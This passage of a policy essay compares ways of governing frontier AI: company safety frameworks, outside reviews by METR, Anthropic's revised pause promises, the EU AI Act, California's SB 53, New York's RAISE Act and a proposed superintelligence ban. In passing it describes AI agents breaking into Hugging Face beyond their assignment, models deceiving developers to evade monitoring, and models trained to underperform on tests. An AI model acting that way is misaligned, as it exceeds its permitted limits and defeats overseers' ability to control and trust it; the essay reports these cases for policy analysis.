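The thresholds that trigger these safeguards are defined with words such as "significantly", "many" and "dramatic". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, welcomes the framework's attention to misalignment inside the company but says it isn't much of a commitment, because it doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. The analysis also calls the High threshold for hacking vague. That threshold depends on a model automating attacks, but a model might help human hackers enormously before it could automate anything. The analysis describes the Critical threshold as "extremely high", a complaint that looks stronger after the break-in at Hugging Face.

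Anthropic concedes part of this criticism. Its policy says the company can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. The policy therefore asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead of passing a fixed list of tests. This avoids tying safety to a test that may be obsolete in a year, but people can disagree about what makes an argument strong.

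METR and Anthropic have disagreed in this way over automated research. In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, after seeing extensive private data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold will not reliably trigger safeguards if a well-informed outsider can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

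The companies also set their own thresholds and judge whether their models have crossed them. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a policy organisation, notes in the case of Astra that "Critical" is a level on OpenAI's own scale and that OpenAI decides which models reach it. It adds that OpenAI disclosed an unusual amount, including facts against its own interest, but that outsiders cannot tell whether the rating matches any other developer's. Anthropic's policy, for example, has no separate threshold for hacking, though the company kept Mythos Preview off general sale because of its hacking ability. According to the analysis of Google DeepMind's latest version, the new section on governance is thin and there is little external accountability.

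Anthropic's policy calls for outside review by people with no financial interest in the company. It also gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can report violations anonymously. But a full external review is compulsory only when both the public report leaves out important information and Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its automated-research threshold, so whether a review is required can depend on the company's own judgement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can also demand a review, and Anthropic has voluntarily invited METR.

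Even invited reviewers may be unable to publish their evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the removals were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate reason, since a safety review should not help rivals build dangerous models faster. But readers have to trust METR for much of the assessment, as readers of Cold War estimates had to trust the CIA.

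### Promises that depend on competitors

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the original version of its policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026, the company replaced that promise with a policy that separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

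Anthropic argues in its defence that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while careless ones continued, it would leave them to set the pace and lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this had not yet happened when it changed the policy, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

This defence works when a developer's safety research lowers other developers' risk by more than its own models add. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that three careless developers each create a 1% yearly risk of disaster and a careful one creates 0.2%, for a total of about 3.2%. The careless developers copy some of the careful one's safety research, and without it each would create a 1.1% risk. If the careful developer paused, the total would rise to about 3.3%. But if its own models carried a 0.5% risk, pausing would lower the total from about 3.5%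 to 3.3%. The break-even point is 0.3%, the combined amount by which its research lowers the other three developers' risk.

So the argument holds only for a company whose models are safe enough and whose research is useful enough, and a company with investors will be tempted to overrate both. The old promise was valuable largely because it took that judgement away from people under pressure to keep going. The example also ignores the possibility that one company's pause would persuade others to pause.

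Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the policy doesn't cover.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

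Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of its length. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during the delay, and other developers have not stopped. The estimate fairly reflects how little one company can slow the field, but the delay could still be worthwhile if six weeks of work make Anthropic's next model much harder to steal or less likely to deceive people. The delay was also voluntary, whereas under an if-then commitment outsiders would have known in advance what would cause a pause and what would end it.

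### Proposals for common thresholds

Anthropic says the best solution is for third parties to oversee all the leading developers. These overseers would decide which companies must analyse their risks and whether the resulting arguments are good enough, and governments would try to agree on standards of evidence. Until such oversight exists, auditors and standards organisations could do some of this work voluntarily. A common rule would also stop developers from using competition as an excuse. In the example above, one careful developer's pause raised the risk slightly, but a pause by all four would reduce the risk to zero for as long as the pause lasted.

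The Michael Dukakis Institute proposes a shared registry of models that have crossed significant thresholds. Each entry would record the tests behind the rating, the tools the model can use and the safeguards it needs. A registry would make it easier to see when one company rates an ability "Critical" and another doesn't rate it at all, but someone would still have to decide which company was right.

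Having the same people assess several companies would help with that, because they could notice when two companies describe similar models differently. METR piloted this approach in February and March 2026 by assessing misalignment risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026).

Unlike separate thresholds, a common threshold that is too high would make every company's safeguards start too late. OpenAI's framework, for example, required no safeguards during development below its Critical capability level, and a common rule copied from it in 2025 would have left the same gap at every other developer. Governments have nevertheless begun to build on these company policies in laws such as California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act.

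## Laws that regulate by capability, by use or by developer

A company's safety policy covers only its own models, but legislators have to decide which models, companies or activities a law covers. Their main options are to regulate models that reach a measured level of ability, models that took a large amount of computing power to train, particular uses of AI, or the companies that develop it.

### One model under four kinds of rule

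Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Students use the model to polish essays, and a hospital uses it to recommend which emergency patients doctors should see first. Tests show that it can also find serious flaws in software.

A capability rule would apply because of the test results. The developer might have to block hacking requests and protect the model's weights from theft, whether its customers were students or doctors. Covering both uses makes sense because a criminal could ask the writing aid for help breaking into a computer system. But the rule wouldn't protect a patient whom the model wrongly sends to the back of the queue, because even a model without dangerous abilities can make that mistake.

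A compute rule uses training compute as a proxy for ability. It would cover this model with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations but not with one of 10²⁶, however well the model did on tests.

Use-based regulation would cover the hospital's system just as fully if it ran on a much weaker model, and would not cover the writing aid. It would also not apply while the developer was still testing the model, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

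A rule about developers, often called entity-based regulation, would apply once the company's revenue or research spending passed a threshold. It would cover everything the company did with the model, including internal tests. It would not cover a small company with an equally capable model, or the hospital, which might have given the model poor instructions.

| Rule based on | Writing aid | Hospital system | Main gap |
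|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | Covered | Covered, but only for dangerous abilities | Ordinary mistakes |
| Training compute | Covered at 10²⁵, not at 10²⁶ | The same | Capable models that took less compute |
| Use | Not covered | Covered | Harm before release, and misuse of everyday products |
| Developer | Covered if the company is large | Covered for the developer's part | Small developers, and mistakes by customers |

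### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, combines rules about uses with a compute threshold. It classes some uses as "high-risk", including hiring, credit, law enforcement and emergency triage. It also classes AI safety components in products such as toys and medical devices as high-risk. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The hospital's system is high-risk, and the writing aid would become high-risk if a university started using it to mark the essays.

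The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models. It presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that the Commission can also consider other evidence. This includes test results and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

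In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the high-risk duties. According to the law firm Cooley, the duties for listed uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, as scheduled. For the next year, the Act will regulate the example model mainly because of its training compute. It will do little about the hospital's use of the model, although the law on medical devices still applies.

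The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made these changes, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national bodies to check compliance. Use-based rules need standards for many different products, so they can take years to put into practice. The hospital's duties may change again, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise both the rules on medical devices and the AI Act's list of product laws.

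The July amendment also narrowed the term "safety component". An AI system now has a safety function only if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system meant only to save time or assist users has no safety function. According to Cooley, such a system will not automatically face the high-risk duties if its failure would not endanger anyone. A company that sells software for summarising patients' notes therefore has a reason to call it a time-saver and to argue that its errors are harmless.

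A new ban treats intention differently for users and suppliers. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Users break the rule only if they use a system for that purpose. Suppliers break it if they market a system intended to make such material, or one that foreseeably and repeatably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A supplier can therefore break the law because of what its system can do, even without a bad motive. The European Union leaves developers free to build the underlying ability to generate images.

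### From the revoked US order to SB 1047

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to notify the US government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, because a fairly small biology model might be dangerous. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

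California's legislature went further in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to have a safety plan, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. It would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He warned in his veto message that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", so a law about the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not people were using it in a high-risk setting.

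Good capability tests would resolve the objection about small models, since testers can find a dangerous ability in a model of any size, but not the objection about settings, which is an argument for regulating uses.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A year later Newsom signed California's SB 53 (2025), which keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. His objection about small models applies to this law too, but it requires much less of developers and does not stop them from releasing a model. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model above the threshold and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

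These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes the capability thresholds they use, their safeguards and how they manage risks from using their own models internally. The state does not choose the thresholds. SB 53 therefore covers companies based on their compute and revenue, and makes the promises in their voluntary policies enforceable. A company that breaks them faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

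SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition covers both misuse and misalignment, so prosecutors don't have to determine which one caused the harm. Because the harm must occur in a single incident, the definition excludes a triage system that harms patients one at a time.

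Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Most of these incidents involve injury, death or catastrophic damage, but developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Evidence of a model's propensities therefore matters under this law, even though the law uses compute to decide which models it covers.

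New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring the two closer, and signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amended text is in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
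|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Heavier duties | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | The same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

The first version was stricter. Its maximum fines were ten times as high, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. An earlier text from the New York State Senate also covered any model that cost more than $5 million to make by distilling a covered model, which means training a new model on the outputs of a larger one. The final definitions omit this clause, so a distilled model seems to be covered only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations. This gap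 is significant because distillation is a cheap way to reproduce much of a large model's ability.

Older laws apply to AI developers of every size. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. These laws have no threshold that could go out of date, but prosecutors mostly use them after something has gone wrong.

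### Why compute is convenient and getting worse

Most governments that chose to regulate by compute would have preferred to measure capability directly. But Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. Someone may already have stolen the model's weights by then.

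Developers can estimate training compute before they buy the computer time. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token of training text. A model with 200 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the European threshold. Bommasani and colleagues add that the companies that run data centres may be able to check the figure.

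A fixed compute threshold can become too high because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If their methods became three times as efficient every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after and 3.7 × 10²⁴ the year after that. New models with that ability would fall below the American thresholds almost immediately and the European one in just over two years. A fixed threshold can also become too low, because as computing gets cheaper, more developers cross it with models that are nowhere near the most capable.

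A model can also do better by reasoning for longer after training. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per weight, or 4 × 10¹¹ for the model with 200 billion weights. A short answer of 1,000 tokens would take 4 × 10¹⁴ operations. Using 100 million tokens, the limit that Britain's AI Security Institute set for its April hacking tests, would take 100,000 times as many. The model's training compute would be the same in both cases. California and New York count the compute used for the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, but not the compute used when people run the model afterwards.

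Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, suggest using compute only to set a minimum level of control, which test results can raise but not lower. Bommasani and colleagues likewise advise against relying on compute alone and think it works best as an easy first filter. California's Department of Technology has to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions in SB 53. Regular reviews can correct a threshold that has become too high or too low, but compute would still be a poor measure of what an individual model can do.

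### Whether safety is a property of the model

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that regulators who focus on models are often focusing on the wrong thing. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they give the example of a criminal who uses a model to write emails that trick people into revealing their passwords. The text of such an email may be ordinary. The harm comes from the link or attachment that the criminal adds, which the model has no access to. A developer could prevent this only by stopping the model from writing ordinary business emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defences that take account of context, such as email filters that check links and attachments.

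One argument for use-based regulation is that only someone who knows the setting can judge how accurate a system's recommendation needs to be. A recommendation that is just a suggestion in a medical quiz could be dangerous in an emergency department.

In his reply, *AI Safety Is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe acknowledged that context often matters, but argued that a model that cannot help design a dangerous virus is safe in that respect whoever uses it. Suppose two models each have a million users, including ten who want to start a pandemic, and only one of the models could help them. If nobody can identify those users, the choice of model largely determines the risk.

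Which side is right depends on the harm. Regulators can leave the model unregulated if someone else can recognise the harmful use and stop it in time, as email companies often can. They have more reason to regulate the model if the harmful use is hard to spot and the damage is hard to reverse, as with a biological virus. Hacking is in between, because defenders can repair flaws and watch their networks, but an attacker may strike before they do.

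O'Keefe's argument is stronger for models with published weights, because anyone can retrain them. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a published Meta model for less than $200. A regulator who waits for a harmful use of such a model may be able to act only against a criminal.

Use-based rules can also be easy to ignore. New York City requires employers to publish audits of some AI hiring tools, but employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues found that only 18 of 391 employers had published an audit. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but the researchers could not tell which. Bommasani and colleagues cite this law as a warning against letting companies decide whether a rule applies to them.

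### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating AI developers as whole companies, much as bank regulators supervise a whole bank as well as its individual loans. The rules would apply to companies that spend a very large amount on AI research and development, perhaps $1 billion a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that many of the risks come from how a company works, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions. Companies also update their models so often that it can be hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

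*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Ball and Ramakrishnan, supports part of this case. It recommends that outside auditors examine a company's computers, software and management together, because a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. For example, an auditor who tested only OpenAI's public products in early July 2026 would have missed the conditions that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

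Company size is a poor guide to danger, though. Bommasani and colleagues warn that common measures such as staff numbers would miss some leading AI developers and might cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. A threshold based on AI spending avoids some of these mistakes. It would also cover a company that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell yet, which California's revenue threshold would miss.

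The risk of missing small developers grows as methods become more efficient. If the cost of developing an ability falls by two-thirds each year, one that costs $1 billion today will cost about $37 million in three years. A company could then develop it while spending far less than Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold. Entity-based rules are therefore better at controlling the first companies to reach a dangerous ability than the companies that reach it later.

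### The proposed ban on superintelligence

The strongest capability rule now before legislators is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Most capability rules let a developer go ahead once it has good enough safeguards, but this bill would make a system illegal because of its abilities alone.

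In a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. Supporters of a ban think that safeguards might fail against a system much more intelligent than people, and that nobody could correct the failure afterwards. They think it would be a mistake to wait for evidence of hostility, because the first clear evidence might arrive too late.

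The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan had already objected to a proposed treaty with the same aim in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in July. He argued that no test separates superintelligence from existing AI, so an effective ban would have to stop all related research and withdraw today's leading systems. Inspectors could not rely on satellite photographs of data centres either, because companies also use them to stream films and process orders. Kaplan wants governments to regulate harmful uses instead.

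Part of Kaplan's case was that AI systems have no goals beyond their instructions. He wrote that the AI that broke into Hugging Face had simply finished its task and reported its results. METR's investigation later found that many of the agents had recognised that the break-in was outside their assignment, which weakens that part of his argument. But his point about the missing test holds whatever motives AI systems have.

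The list of precursor traits is meant to make a ban workable before anyone agrees on what superintelligence is. But a precursor must appear early to be a useful warning, so some existing systems may already have it. For example, if the ability to break into a defended network without human help were a precursor, GPT-6.2 Astra would probably qualify. *Reason* magazine made this objection in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026).

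Supporters could reply that the bill covers existing systems deliberately, because a rule that took effect only at the edge of superintelligence would leave no margin for error. This position is coherent, but they would then need to show that the danger justifies giving up systems people already use to repair software and do scientific research, as well as systems that do not exist yet.

A ban on fewer activities would be easier to defend. According to *Reason*, Casar said in November that a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Legislators would still have to decide how much automation to allow, since AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies.

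### Evidence, timing, cost and evasion

| Approach | Evidence a regulator needs | When it can apply | Main cost | Easiest way to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Good tests with access to the model | After at least some training | Testing, and delays to useful models | Test the model badly, or train it to underperform |
| Compute | Records of training | Before training | Duties for large but harmless models | Use more efficient methods, distillation or longer reasoning |
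| Use | Knowledge of each setting | Usually once someone plans to sell or use a system | Standards and inspectors for many industries | Describe the use as something else |
| Developer | Company accounts | Before training | Duties for harmless work at large companies | Develop the model in a small independent company |
| Ban | Agreement on which traits to forbid | Before or during training | The benefits of every forbidden system | Work in secret or in another country |

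Compute is cheap to measure, but tests are more accurate, so a regulator can save money by testing only the models that exceed a compute threshold. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, ten of which are dangerous, and a full test of one model costs $1 million. Testing every model would cost $1 billion. If 20 models exceed the threshold, including eight of the dangerous ones, testing only those 20 would cost $20 million and miss two dangerous models.

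The regulator could then give the other 980 models a quick test at $10,000 each, for another $9.8 million. If this test caught half of the remaining dangerous models, the regulator would miss one of the ten and spend about $30 million in total, plus the cost of fully testing any models that the quick test flagged. If developers could easily train models to fail the quick test on purpose, the $9.8 million would achieve very little.

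No version of this screening would protect the hospital's patients. The health regulator would still need to check how often the triage system puts people in the wrong order, and whether doctors notice when it does. A model could fail that check even if it had passed every test for dangerous abilities or was too small to reach any compute threshold.
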